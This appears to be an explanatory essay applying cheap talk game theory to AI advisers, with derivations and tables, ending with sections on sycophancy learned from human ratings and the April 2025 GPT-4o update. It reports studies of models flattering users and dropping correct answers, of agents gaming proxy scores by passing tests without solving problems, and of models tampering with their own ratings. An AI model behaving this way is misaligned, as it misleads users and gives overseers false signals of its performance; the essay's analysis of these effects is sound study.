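# Can a trained AI model's objective be treated as a fixed bias in cheap talk theory?

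## Cheap talk and what its bias parameter assumes

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that is free to send, binds nobody and can't be verified by outsiders. Saying "I work hard" in a job interview is cheap talk, whereas economists study a university degree, which takes years to earn, as signalling. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk between parties whose interests partly conflict. An informed sender advises an uninformed receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender prefers a somewhat different action from the one that is best for the receiver, and in the most widely used version of the model a single number, the bias b, measures the whole disagreement.

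*Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim 2017), a survey that shares the 1982 paper's title, lists applications of cheap talk to legislative debate, credit ratings, stock reports and Federal Reserve announcements. Language models now give advice too, and their objectives may differ from those of the people who consult them. Whether this difference can be treated as b, so that the theory's results apply, depends on what b stands for in the original game.

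### The game

The state is a number θ between 0 and 1. The sender knows θ, while the receiver knows only how likely each value is. The sender chooses a message m, the receiver reads it and chooses an action a, and the game ends with these payoffs:

Receiver: −(a − θ)²

Sender: −(a − θ − b)²

The receiver does best when a equals θ, and the sender does best when a equals θ + b. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model, the lecturer suggests reading θ as the action the receiver would choose with full knowledge. If the receiver is a central bank, θ can be the right interest rate, even though an economy has many dimensions. An adviser with a positive b agrees with the bank that some conditions call for higher rates than others, but always wants the rate a little higher than the bank does. The model is called cheap talk because the message m appears in neither payoff.

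In cheap talk, neither player can make a binding promise. Wolitzky's graduate lecture notes (2024, *Lecture 4*) distinguish it from three related games. If the sender could commit in advance to a rule for reporting, the game would be Bayesian persuasion. If the receiver could commit to a rule for responding, it would be delegation. If some messages were available only in some states, as a genuine receipt is, it would be verifiable disclosure. In cheap talk, the sender learns θ and sends whatever message serves it best, and the receiver takes the best action given what the message implies. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. With these payoffs, the receiver's best response to a message is the average value of θ across the states in which the sender would have sent it.

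Full honesty is not an equilibrium. If b = 0.08 and the receiver believes every report, a sender in state 0.30 will say 0.38 and get exactly the action it wants. If the receiver corrects for the bias by subtracting 0.08 from every report, the sender will say 0.46 instead. Knowing b doesn't remove the sender's incentive to mislead, because any code that lets the receiver work out every state exactly must contain a message that means 0.38, and a sender in state 0.30 will use it.

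### Solving the uniform case

The sender can still convey some information by being vague. Suppose every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the sender says only "low" or "high". If the line between them were at 1/2, the receiver would respond to "low" with 1/4 and to "high" with 3/4, and a sender whose state was just below the line would prefer 3/4 because of its bias. So the line has to move down. This widens the "high" range and puts the receiver's response to "high" further above the line, until the two responses are equally far from the action that a sender at the line wants.

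The same reasoning works for any number of ranges. Call the cutoffs θ₁, θ₂ and so on, with θ₀ = 0 and θ_N = 1. A receiver who learns that the state lies between two neighbouring cutoffs picks the midpoint. A sender exactly at cutoff θᵢ must be indifferent between the midpoint below it and the midpoint above it. Its payoff falls away symmetrically on either side of θᵢ + b, so that point must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

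θᵢ + b = ½ [(θᵢ₋₁ + θᵢ)/2 + (θᵢ + θᵢ₊₁)/2]

Rearranging gives

θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ = (θᵢ − θᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one before it by 4b. If the lowest has length ℓ₁, the N lengths add up to Nℓ₁ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. So ℓ₁ = 1/N − 2(N − 1)b, and the cutoffs are θᵢ = i/N − 2i(N − i)b. The lowest interval must have positive length, so an equilibrium with N intervals exists only when 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. The most informative equilibrium uses the largest N that satisfies this condition.

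The receiver's loss is the expected squared distance between the action and θ. Inside an interval of length ℓ that distance averages ℓ²/12, and the state lands there with probability ℓ, so the total is the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, as Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, also derive. The lengths spread evenly around their mean 1/N in steps of 4b, and expanding the cubes gives a closed form:

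Receiver's loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what N equal intervals would cost. The second is the price of making them unequal, which the bias forces.

With b = 0.08, three intervals pass the test (2 × 3 × 2 × 0.08 = 0.96, which is below 1) and four do not (2 × 4 × 3 × 0.08 = 1.92). The cutoffs are 0.013 and 0.347, and the receiver responds to the three messages with 0.007, 0.18 and 0.673. At the upper cutoff the sender's ideal action is 0.427, which is 0.247 away from both 0.18 and 0.673, so the sender is indifferent between the two messages. The receiver's expected loss is 0.0093 + 0.0171, or about 0.026. Without advice the receiver would always choose 1/2 and have an expected loss of 1/12, about 0.083, so biased advice removes roughly two thirds of the loss.

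The same calculation for other biases, with the most informative equilibrium in each case:

| Bias b | Intervals | Cutoffs | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The number of intervals is a crude measure of how much is communicated. At b = 0.08, the lowest of the three intervals covers barely more than one percent of the states, and the two-interval equilibrium has a loss of 0.027, almost the same as the three-interval one. As b rises to a threshold, an interval shrinks to nothing, while the loss rises without a jump.

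That two-interval equilibrium exists alongside the three-interval one, and so does an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information. Crawford and Sobel favoured the most informative equilibrium, partly because both players prefer it before the state is known. Blume and colleagues point out that equilibrium analysis by itself doesn't explain how players reach an equilibrium, which one they reach, or whether they reach one at all. Wolitzky reports a later argument for the most informative equilibrium, from work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which rules out any equilibrium where a sender in the lowest state would gain by proving that it is there. At b = 0.08, a sender in state 0 has an ideal action of 0.08. The two-interval equilibrium gives it 0.17, which is 0.09 away, whereas an action of 0 would be only 0.08 away, so the sender would rather prove its state. Only the three-interval equilibrium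 passes this test.

Crawford and Sobel proved the interval result for a much wider class of payoffs and distributions than the uniform case. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof, gives a counterexample and supplies a correct version, and the theorem still holds.

### Six predictions

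1. An uninformative equilibrium always exists. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to put information into one, and if messages carry no information the receiver is right to ignore them. This holds in every cheap talk game, whatever the bias.

2. Full revelation is impossible for any b above zero. The result needs a continuous state, so that the sender can shade its report by a small amount. Wolitzky works a case with only four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With b = 3/16, a sender in state 0 gains by posing as 1/4. With b at 1/8 or less, the smallest available lie overshoots so far that honesty becomes an equilibrium again.

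3. Information comes in coarse intervals. The sender in effect names a range, and the ranges widen in the direction of the bias: an adviser who leans high is precise about low states and vague about high ones.

4. Less passes as b grows. This compares the most informative equilibrium at one bias with the most informative at another. It does not rule out that a nearly unbiased adviser and a suspicious listener settle into exchanging nothing.

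5. Nothing passes once b reaches 1/4. The number belongs to the uniform distribution with squared losses; a different distribution moves it.

6. The receiver is not fooled on average. The receiver's action after each message equals the average state behind that message, so the average action equals the average state, 1/2, however large b is. The sender never succeeds in pushing actions up overall. Its expected loss is the receiver's loss plus b², which is why both of them prefer more informative equilibria, and why the sender too would be better off if it could bind itself to honesty. At b = 0.08 an honest sender would lose 0.0064. The equilibrium costs it 0.033.

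### What the constant assumes

Writing the conflict as b involves five assumptions, and they are logically separate.

The bias is a preference over the receiver's action a, and it enters the sender's payoff only through a. Lying, being liked and sounding confident matter to such a sender only if they change what the receiver does.

The bias is also constant across states. Blume and colleagues describe it as "a constant incentive to exaggerate". Much of the theory doesn't need this assumption. In Wolitzky's account of the general model, the sender's ideal action need only exceed the receiver's by some minimum margin in every state, and every equilibrium still divides the states into a limited number of intervals. The steps of 4b and the threshold of 1/4 do depend on a constant bias.

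Somebody or something outside the game sets b before play begins, and nothing that either player does afterwards alters it.

Both players know b and the distribution of θ, and each knows that the other knows. When a student at the MIT lecture asked about this, the lecturer answered that a decision maker who is unsure of an adviser's leanings makes "an interesting extension", but that the bias is common knowledge in the basic game. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes one such extension, by Morgan and Stocken, in which a sender whose interests match the receiver's can reveal sufficiently low states perfectly.

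Finally, the theory assumes that the players are in equilibrium. The sender predicts how the receiver will interpret each message and picks the one that leads to the best action for itself, given its bias b. The receiver has correct beliefs about the sender's strategy.

An insurance agent on commission fits these assumptions fairly well. The agent wants the customer to buy more cover than they need. The employer set the commission schedule before the two met, a disclosure rule may require the agent to reveal it, and the agent has learned from years of practice what customers believe. Commissions vary by product and some customers are more suspicious than others, but these departures from the assumptions are modest.

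### How a language model gets its objective

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text, and an optimisation procedure gradually adjusts the weights solely to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The collection contains both careful medical advice and sales patter, and a pretrained model can continue either.

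Developers then turn this predictor into an assistant. They usually train it first on example conversations, then on people's judgements of which of its two answers to the same request is better. Such judgements are expensive, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score, and the larger the gap between two scores, the higher the predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, typically with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, though in some variants another AI model or an automatic check supplies the judgements. When training ends, the developers freeze the weights and release the model, which receives no reward in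 ordinary conversations.

### The objection

This procedure seems to fit the five assumptions less well than a commission schedule does. In the usual set-up, raters score text without following the advice and reporting the result, so the reward can depend only on how the answer reads, not on the action a. Training may instil a habit of producing certain kinds of answer, without any preference about what anyone does next. Such a habit need not lean the same way on every subject. The same assistant could overstate the danger of a mild symptom and understate the flaws in a business plan. The lean isn't clearly external either, because the judges resemble the users, and where developers train on users' own ratings, the receiver has helped to create it. It is also hard to treat the lean as common knowledge, because it is spread over the model's weights rather than written in a contract like the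 agent's commission, and the developers can only estimate it by testing.

There is a reasonable defence of b against much of this. Economists use b to summarise how human advisers behave, without believing that advisers carry a constant around in their heads. A tester could do the same for a language model by measuring, topic by topic, how far its advice moves people from their own best action. If the lean turned out to be fairly stable and widely known, its origin in ratings would matter no more than the origin of an agent's greed. This defence answers the objection about where the bias comes from and, with enough testing, the objections about whether it is constant and publicly known. It does little to support the assumption that the sender plays the equilibrium, on which there is some evidence.

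Hasani Balyani and colleagues, in a preprint, tested eight language models as senders, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each prompt stated θ, b and the sender's own payoff, as a formula or in words, so the experiment imposed the assumptions most open to doubt, namely that the sender has a preference over actions that is constant, external and known to it. The researchers then fitted a statistical receiver to each model's messages and measured how much information about θ it could recover, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). At b = 0.08 the most informative equilibrium scores 0.22, but the models averaged 0.85, excluding one that too often broke the required format. The models mostly stated a number very close to θ + b rather than a range, so the receiver could closely recover θ by subtracting b. Information fell as b rose, in line with the fourth prediction, but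 only from nearly 1 at zero bias to 0.82 at b = 0.12, where the equilibrium value is 0.18.

Inability explains at most part of this. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. Doing so made the sender worse off in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. A receiver that has already learned the sender's code takes the action θ, which gives the sender a loss of b², or 0.0064 at b = 0.08, compared with 0.033 in equilibrium. A strategic sender facing such a receiver would do better still by adding another 0.08 to its report, and this incentive is why honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the 1982 model. The models had no chance to discover the incentive,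 because each message was a one-time interaction with a receiver that the researchers built afterwards.

The experiment also tested a bias stated in the prompt, which may work quite differently from one learned in training. It does show that stating a bias to a language model is not enough to make it report in intervals.

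## Conflicts of interest that are chosen before the conversation

An AI model's bias comes from training, but that alone doesn't put the model outside cheap talk theory, because economists since 1982 have built versions of the theory that don't assume the bias, b, is set externally. Antić and Persico (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Endogenous Conflict of Interest*, add a stage before the conversation in which each party acquires a stake in the outcome, and the stakes determine how much the parties disagree. Their examples involve shareholders and chief executives. A developer that spends money to make a language model's advice less slanted similarly chooses a bias before the conversation.

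### How a stake becomes a bias

The game runs in four steps:

1. Each party acquires a stake at some cost, for example by buying shares. Everyone can see who holds what.
2. The sender learns the state θ and sends a message.
3. The receiver chooses an action a.
4. The parties receive payoffs that depend on the action, the state and their own stakes.

In the simplest version, party i has the payoff −(a − θ + tᵢ + kᵢ)², where tᵢ is a taste that it starts with and kᵢ is its stake. Its ideal action is θ − tᵢ − kᵢ. Subtracting the receiver's ideal action from the sender's gives

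b = (t_R + k_R) − (t_S + k_S)

After the first step, both sides know the bias b and play the ordinary cheap talk game. A fixed bias is the special case in which stakes do not affect preferences.

The share example is more realistic. An expert investor advises a controlling shareholder on how much capital to put into a venture whose expected return is θ. Both are risk-averse, and whoever owns more of the venture bears more of its risk. A person with 40 percent of the shares therefore wants the venture to receive a quarter of the capital that an equally risk-averse person with 10 percent wants. The two agree if they are equally risk-averse and own equal shares, or if one is twice as risk-averse and owns half as much.

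A stake that brings the sender's interests closer to the receiver's benefits the sender in two ways. The sender likes the receiver's decisions better, whatever the messages convey, and the messages also convey more, which improves the decisions. The receiver gains only from the better messages, since it was already choosing the action that suited it. Antić and Persico give a formula that smooths over changes in the number of intervals. Under this formula, at b = 0.1, a small reduction in the bias is worth about 0.47 per unit to the sender, of which 0.2 is the direct benefit and 0.27 comes from better communication, and only 0.27 per unit to the receiver.

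### Markets, employers and hidden stakes

Suppose investors trade a fixed supply of shares before the sender learns θ. An investor whose holding makes them want a different action from the receiver's will pay for a holding that brings their preferred action closer to the receiver's, and the receiver will likewise pay to move closer to the sender. Once everyone wants the same action, nobody will pay to change their holding, so this allocation is a market equilibrium. Perfect alignment makes perfect communication possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two people who agree can still settle into an uninformative equilibrium.

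This works only if the receiver can trade. If a founder keeps a fixed 25 percent of a company, perfect communication becomes impossible once three or more other investors compete with the sender for shares, even if all of them are equally averse to risk. Their demand raises the price, so the sender buys too few shares to be as cautious as the founder. Every additional share the sender bought would improve the founder's decisions and therefore everybody's returns, but the sender would pay the full price of the share and receive only part of that benefit.

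A board that pays its chief executive in salary and shares wants both effort and honest advice. For honest advice alone, it would choose the number of shares that aligns the executive's interests with its own. But more shares always induce more effort, so Antić and Persico conclude that the best contract gives the executive more than that number and that communication will be imperfect. With too much at risk, the executive becomes more cautious than the board and misreports what they know. The board allows for this, so the company's strategy is less well informed but not too cautious on average. However, Antić and Persico prove only that the executive gets at least as many shares as alignment requires. In the most informative equilibrium, even a slight misalignment makes communication noticeably worse, so a board that cares little about effort could stop at alignment.

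Incentives to align are weaker if the parties acquire their stakes in secret. A receiver who can't see that the sender has moved closer keeps responding to messages as before. The sender can adjust its own messages, but a small adjustment brings it no gain, because at each cutoff it was already indifferent between the messages on either side. The sender is left with only the direct benefit of a smaller bias. At b = 0.1, its motive to reduce the bias falls from 0.47 per unit to 0.2, and the receiver's falls to zero.

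### When the adviser chooses what to learn

A conflict can also arise from what the expert knows. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2019) study an expert and a decision maker whose ideal actions differ but are correlated, and let the expert choose how much to learn about each. The decision maker gives less weight to the advice of an expert who has studied only the expert's own ideal action. According to a companion paper, *Information, Authority, and Communication in Organizations* (2019), how much less depends on how relevant the information is to each side. If the correlation is 0.5, the decision maker moves only half as far as such an expert would like. An expert who learns things equally useful to both has no reason to mislead, and where experts choose to learn such things, asking for advice works better than letting the expert decide.

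Hiding the sender's earlier choice from the receiver can help in models of this kind. Pei (2015), in *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, keeps the bias fixed but makes the sender pay for information, and shows that the sender passes on everything it learns if the receiver can't observe how much information it acquires. This is because the sender could have saved the cost of learning anything it planned to withhold. The result no longer holds when the receiver can observe how much the sender acquires, because acquiring less may then change how the receiver responds. So whether it helps for the receiver to observe the sender's earlier choice depends on what the sender is choosing.

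### A developer who pays to reduce the bias

In the simple case, suppose that a developer can pay to lower b, that users learn the new value, and that the model and its users then play the most informative equilibrium. Cutting b from 0.5 to 0.3 leaves the user's loss at 0.083, because both values are above 1/4. Cutting b from 0.3 to 0.1 makes two messages possible, with the cutoff at 0.3, and lowers the loss to 0.031.

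Once b is below 1/4, each 0.01 cut in the bias reduces the user's loss by roughly 0.0033, while cuts that leave b above 1/4 don't reduce it at all. The rate is fairly even below 1/4 because the closed form for the receiver's loss equals exactly b/3 at each value of b where the number of intervals changes (1/4, 1/12, 1/24 and so on) and is slightly below b/3 in between.

This makes it a poor choice to reduce the bias only partly. Suppose each unit of reduction costs c, measured on the same scale as the user's loss, and the developer cares about that loss as much as the user does. Removing a bias of b = 0.3 costs 0.3c and saves 0.083, so it is worth doing if c is below 0.28. Removing a bias of b = 0.5 is worth doing only if c is below 0.17. In both cases, removing the whole bias is better than any partial cut that beats doing nothing. Antić and Persico similarly find that a receiver who can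 buy alignment at a constant price buys either as little as possible or enough to agree with the sender completely.

A constant price per unit of bias probably understates the cost of removing it, since the last part of a bias may be the hardest to remove. If every halving of b costs 0.025, a developer that starts at 0.3 will reduce the bias to about 0.13 and stop. One that starts at 0.5 will do nothing, because reducing the bias to 1/4 costs money and yields no benefit. The developers with the most biased models then have the least reason to begin. A developer that releases an update only if it helps users decide better would reject every small step between 0.5 and 1/4, although later steps can't help users without them. Measuring the bias directly would show the progress made by these early steps.

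The flat stretch exists because users know the bias and ignore the reports. A user who takes every report at face value has a loss of b², which falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and then to 0.01 over the same two cuts, so the first cut helps the most. The threshold also depends on the sender playing the equilibrium. Most of the senders that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested had a slant that a user who knew b could subtract. With senders like these, reducing b would help such a user very little at any level of b.

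### Who pays and who benefits

The employer in Antić and Persico's model sets the contract and makes the decision. With a language model, a developer usually sets the objective and a user makes the decision, so the developer gains from better advice only to the extent that it can charge for it. If it captures half of the user's benefit, the highest price at which it will remove a bias of 0.3 falls from 0.28 per unit to 0.14. Like the sender who buys too few shares, the developer pays the whole cost of an improvement that mostly benefits others. Some developers may also profit from the bias, for example by steering users to their own products. Where users' ratings shape the training, users help set the objective.

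The market result is harder still to apply to language models. It relies partly on the sender gaining directly from agreeing with the receiver, even when no information passes. In the simple version, a sender that reduces its bias from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers its own loss by 0.16, so it has a reason to keep reducing its bias through the range where the receiver gains nothing. The developer, not the model, buys the model's objective, and the developer gets this direct gain only if its own preferences change with the model's.

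*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models the party that pays more closely. Firms in this model entrust computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it to raising a proxy score, for example by passing tests without solving the problem. Owners can buy verification, such as hidden tests, and each unit reduces the agent's weight on the score by the same proportion. When all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which reduces every owner's return. If diversion carried no wider risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. If diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms, owners may buy too much or too little verification, though moving a little spending from capacity to verification does raise welfare. The agents give no advice, so the model has no implications for thresholds in b, but it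 does give a reason to doubt that private spending on alignment is always too low.

### Whether users can see the change

Share registers and pay disclosures can make an adviser's financial stakes public. It is less clear whether a model's bias is public in the same sense, and researchers make opposite assumptions. Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat language models as advisers that can't commit to a reporting policy that outsiders could verify. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) assumes that each AI provider commits to a rule for its conversations, and in one version of the game everyone can observe the rule. Assuming an observable rule is stronger than assuming that the bias b is known, because a user who knows only the bias still has to work out what the model will say.

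The value of reducing the model's bias depends heavily on whether users change their expectations to match. In the last column of this table, users still expect the old bias, and the model sends whichever existing message suits its new one.

| Change in b | User's loss before | Loss after, if users know | Loss after, if users don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
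| 0.1 to 0 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.026 |

In the last row, users still respond to the two messages with 0.15 and 0.65. An unbiased model switches from the low message to the high one at 0.4 instead of 0.3, which helps a little, but it cannot convey anything more precise to users who expect bias.

Users would eventually form correct expectations about how much a developer spends, but this doesn't restore the incentive. Suppose a developer starts at b = 0.3, pays 0.1 per unit of reduction and cares fully about users' losses. If users can see the result, the developer removes the whole bias, spending 0.03 to avoid a loss of 0.083. If they can't, there is an equilibrium in which users ignore the model, the developer gets no return on alignment and spends nothing, and the users are right to ignore it. In better equilibria, users expect some effort and the developer makes it, but the bias never falls below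 0.075. It can't reach zero because, if users believed every report, a tiny remaining bias would do them almost no harm and the developer would save the expense of removing it. Credible outside tests would therefore be valuable to a developer that wants to align its model, even if they revealed nothing about how to do it.

### Aiming at a bias and missing

A board that grants an executive 5 percent of the shares knows the size of the executive's stake, but training sets a model's objective less exactly. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) describes one possibility, in which each model's objective equals the user's on average, because that is the target, but varies widely because alignment is hard.

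If training gives a model a bias of 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, the average bias is zero, but the user of any one model has a loss of 0.031 either way, the same as if the developer had aimed at 0.1 and hit it. Imprecise training can help users when the intended bias is further from zero. A model with a bias of exactly 0.3 leaves the user with a loss of 0.083. If training instead produces 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability, and users learn which, the expected loss is 0.057, because a bias of 0.5 is no worse for them than 0.3. A developer that could train several versions, test them and release the least biased one would reduce the loss further, but only if its tests could tell the versions apart.

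## Advisors trained on the user's approval

In the games of shares and contracts, someone sets the bias on purpose, but a language model can acquire a bias that nobody chose. If the people whose ratings train it prefer answers that agree with them, it becomes more likely to agree with users, and its bias then comes from the mistaken beliefs that its advice should have corrected. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

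### A reward for agreeing

Suppose the user expects the state to be μ. A rater who cares only about accuracy gives the highest score to a report m that equals θ, and a rater who wants confirmation gives it to a report that equals μ. Let the approval weight w be the share of the reward that depends on confirmation:

Advisor's reward: −(1 − w)(m − θ)² − w(m − μ)²

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives (1 − w)(m − θ) + w(m − μ) = 0, so the best report is

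m = (1 − w)θ + wμ

and its distance from the truth is

m − θ = w(μ − θ)

If w = 0.25 and θ = 0.30, a user who expects 0.30 gets a report of 0.30, one who expects 0.70 gets 0.40, and one who expects 0.10 gets 0.25. In the same state, the model reports θ accurately to the first user, overstates it to the second and understates it to the third. The report's error grows with the user's own error, so it is largest for the users who most need advice.

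A fixed b cannot produce this pattern, and fitting one can hide the problem completely. If every state is equally likely and the user expects 1/2, the gap is positive in low states and negative in high ones. The report is biased inward, towards the user's expectation, but the gap averages zero. A tester who averaged the model's errors would therefore find no bias, whatever the value of w. To detect it, the tester has to measure how far the report moves when only the user's expectation changes.

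Even a user who takes flattering reports at face value gains something from them. Their loss is w²(μ − θ)², compared with (μ − θ)² if they had acted on their own expectation μ. The advice removes 94 percent of the loss at w = 0.25 and 36 percent at w = 0.8. If the user would otherwise have asked a better adviser, however, relying on the model leaves them worse off.

### A reward on the message

The advisor's reward depends on the message m and not on the action a, so the game is no longer pure cheap talk.

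This changes what happens when the user tries to correct for the bias. A sender with b = 0.08 responds to a receiver who subtracts 0.08 by exaggerating more. An advisor with an approval reward has no reason to respond, because its reward is the same whatever the user does afterwards. A user who knows w and μ can therefore recover the truth:

θ = (m − wμ)/(1 − w)

The user who expected 0.70 and got 0.40 works out (0.40 − 0.175)/0.75, which is 0.30.

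A user who doesn't know w can find it by asking twice, in separate conversations, and stating a different expectation each time. Suppose the report is 0.275 when they say they expect 0.20, and 0.375 when they say they expect 0.60. The stated expectation rose by 0.40 and the report by 0.10, so w is 0.25 and θ is 0.30. Asking without revealing an expectation would be simpler, but the wording of a question often reveals one.

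In this model, full revelation is the only equilibrium for any w below 1, but it requires precise reports. Suppose the wording of an answer adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The user's correction divides by 1 − w, which raises the standard deviation of the error to 0.067 at w = 0.25 and to 0.5 at w = 0.9. At w = 1 the report is always μ, so the user learns nothing from it.

### Advisors with a stake in the action as well

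An advisor might care about both its words and their effect. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, gives the sender this payoff in his main example:

Sender: −(a − θ − b)² − k(m − θ)²

The first term is the standard one. The second penalizes a false message, and k measures the size of the penalty. Kartik's examples of the penalty are the risk that an audit catches a false tax return, the work of falsifying a company's accounts, and a plain dislike of lying.

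The approval reward belongs to the same family. It equals −(m − r)² − w(1 − w)(θ − μ)², where r = (1 − w)θ + wμ. The message doesn't affect the second term, so the reward acts as a lying cost that is lowest for the flattering message, m = r. Kartik's general model allows this because it doesn't require the truthful message to have the lowest cost.

Consider what such costs do at b = 0.3, where pure cheap talk conveys nothing. Let k also be 0.3, with truth as the cheapest message. In the equilibria on which Kartik concentrates, low states reveal themselves but exaggerate, according to the rule

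e^(−km/b) = 1 − (k/b)(m − θ)

A sender in state 0.10 claims 0.48, and the receiver, who knows the sender's rule, infers 0.10. The sender would do worse by honestly claiming 0.10, because the receiver expects exaggeration and would infer about 0.005. Claims rise faster than states but cannot exceed 1, so every sender in a state above 0.24 claims 1, and the receiver responds with 0.62. The receiver's loss is 0.036, compared with 0.083 when lying carries no penalty.

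Full revelation fails here only because the message scale has a top. Kartik notes that it can return if the message with the smallest penalty in the highest state lies below the top and k is large enough. Approval training meets the first condition unless the user already expects the highest state.

The table compares the 1982 model's six predictions with those of both variants. The last column covers the uniform case, with the smallest penalty on the true message, in the equilibria that Kartik studies.

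| Prediction with a fixed bias | Approval reward on messages only | Biased sender with lying costs |
|---|---|---|
| An uninformative equilibrium always exists | False if w < 1 | True only if b is at least k + 1/4 |
| Full revelation is impossible | False if w < 1 | True |
| Information comes in intervals | Reports are exact | Low states are exact, high states form intervals |
| Less passes as b grows | Noisy reports lose more as w grows | More passes as k grows |
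| Nothing passes from b = 1/4 | Nothing passes at w = 1 | The threshold rises to k + 1/4 |
| The receiver is not fooled on average | True if the user knows w and μ | True |

The sixth prediction holds up best because it depends on the receiver's knowledge rather than the sender's incentives. But it also fails most easily in practice, because a user who doesn't realise that a model flatters has no reason to correct for it.

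### What raters reward

The approval model assumes that people reward agreement and that training passes this preference on to the model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined both assumptions in an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta by changing what the user appeared to believe while keeping the question the same. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and less when the user claimed to dislike it. They often abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent.

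Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the one they preferred. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model used these labels to predict people's choices and was right 71.3 percent of the time, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. In a separate test, crowd-workers usually preferred a good correction of a misconception to a persuasive endorsement of it, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot. These raters did not hold the misconceptions, so a wish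 to have their own beliefs confirmed can't explain their choices.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a later, live study of people who did have something at stake. After adjustment for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, sycophancy raised people's rating of the answer's quality by 0.38 points, their likelihood of returning by 0.51 and their trust in the model's performance by 0.30. Sycophancy also raised their conviction that they were in the right by 1.06 points and lowered their willingness to repair a conflict by 0.51.

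These results support the approval model's account of where w comes from, but they suggest that users don't make the corrections the model allows. A user who knew w would discount an agreeable answer, but these participants trusted it more. The pattern is older than language models. Jaquiery and Yeung, psychologists at Oxford, cite earlier research in which people gave more weight to advisors who tended to agree with their initial opinions.

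### From a slight preference to a strong one

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can enlarge a lean as small as 6 percentage points. If reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model finds the exact optimum, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favors higher reward.

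Suppose that raters pick the agreeing answer 56 percent of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. The usual formula for turning choices into rewards sets the difference in reward equal to the logarithm of the odds, which is ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 1.27. If the starting model endorses a user's false belief 20 percent of the time, the share rises to 24 percent at β = 1, 40 percent at β = 4 and 63 percent at β = 8. If it starts at 1 percent, the share reaches only 6.5 percent at β = 8.

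Shapira and colleagues conclude that the shift generally depends on how uncertain the starting model is. If a model almost always corrects a particular mistake, it produces hardly any agreeing answers for training to reinforce. The approval weight therefore can't be a single number for a whole model. It will be small on settled facts and larger where the model is uncertain, which is also where users are most likely to need help.

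Average rewards also don't always show which kind of answer training will make more common. Suppose every correction earns 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, earns 3. Corrections earn more on average, and mild training at β = 0.5 makes them more common. At β = 1, the high reward for charming answers has more effect, and agreement becomes more common instead. Something like this may explain the mixed results Sharma and colleagues got with Claude 2's preference model. Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced two forms of sycophancy, whereas two forms increased during reinforcement learning.

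In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that answers agreeing with the user and answers correcting the user often received different rewards, and that these differences shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a model can also influence the ratings themselves, because developers collect them on the model's own answers.

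### The GPT-4o update

In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the model's approval weight, apparently without meaning to. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT and had some 500 million weekly users. The new version, fully rolled out on 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

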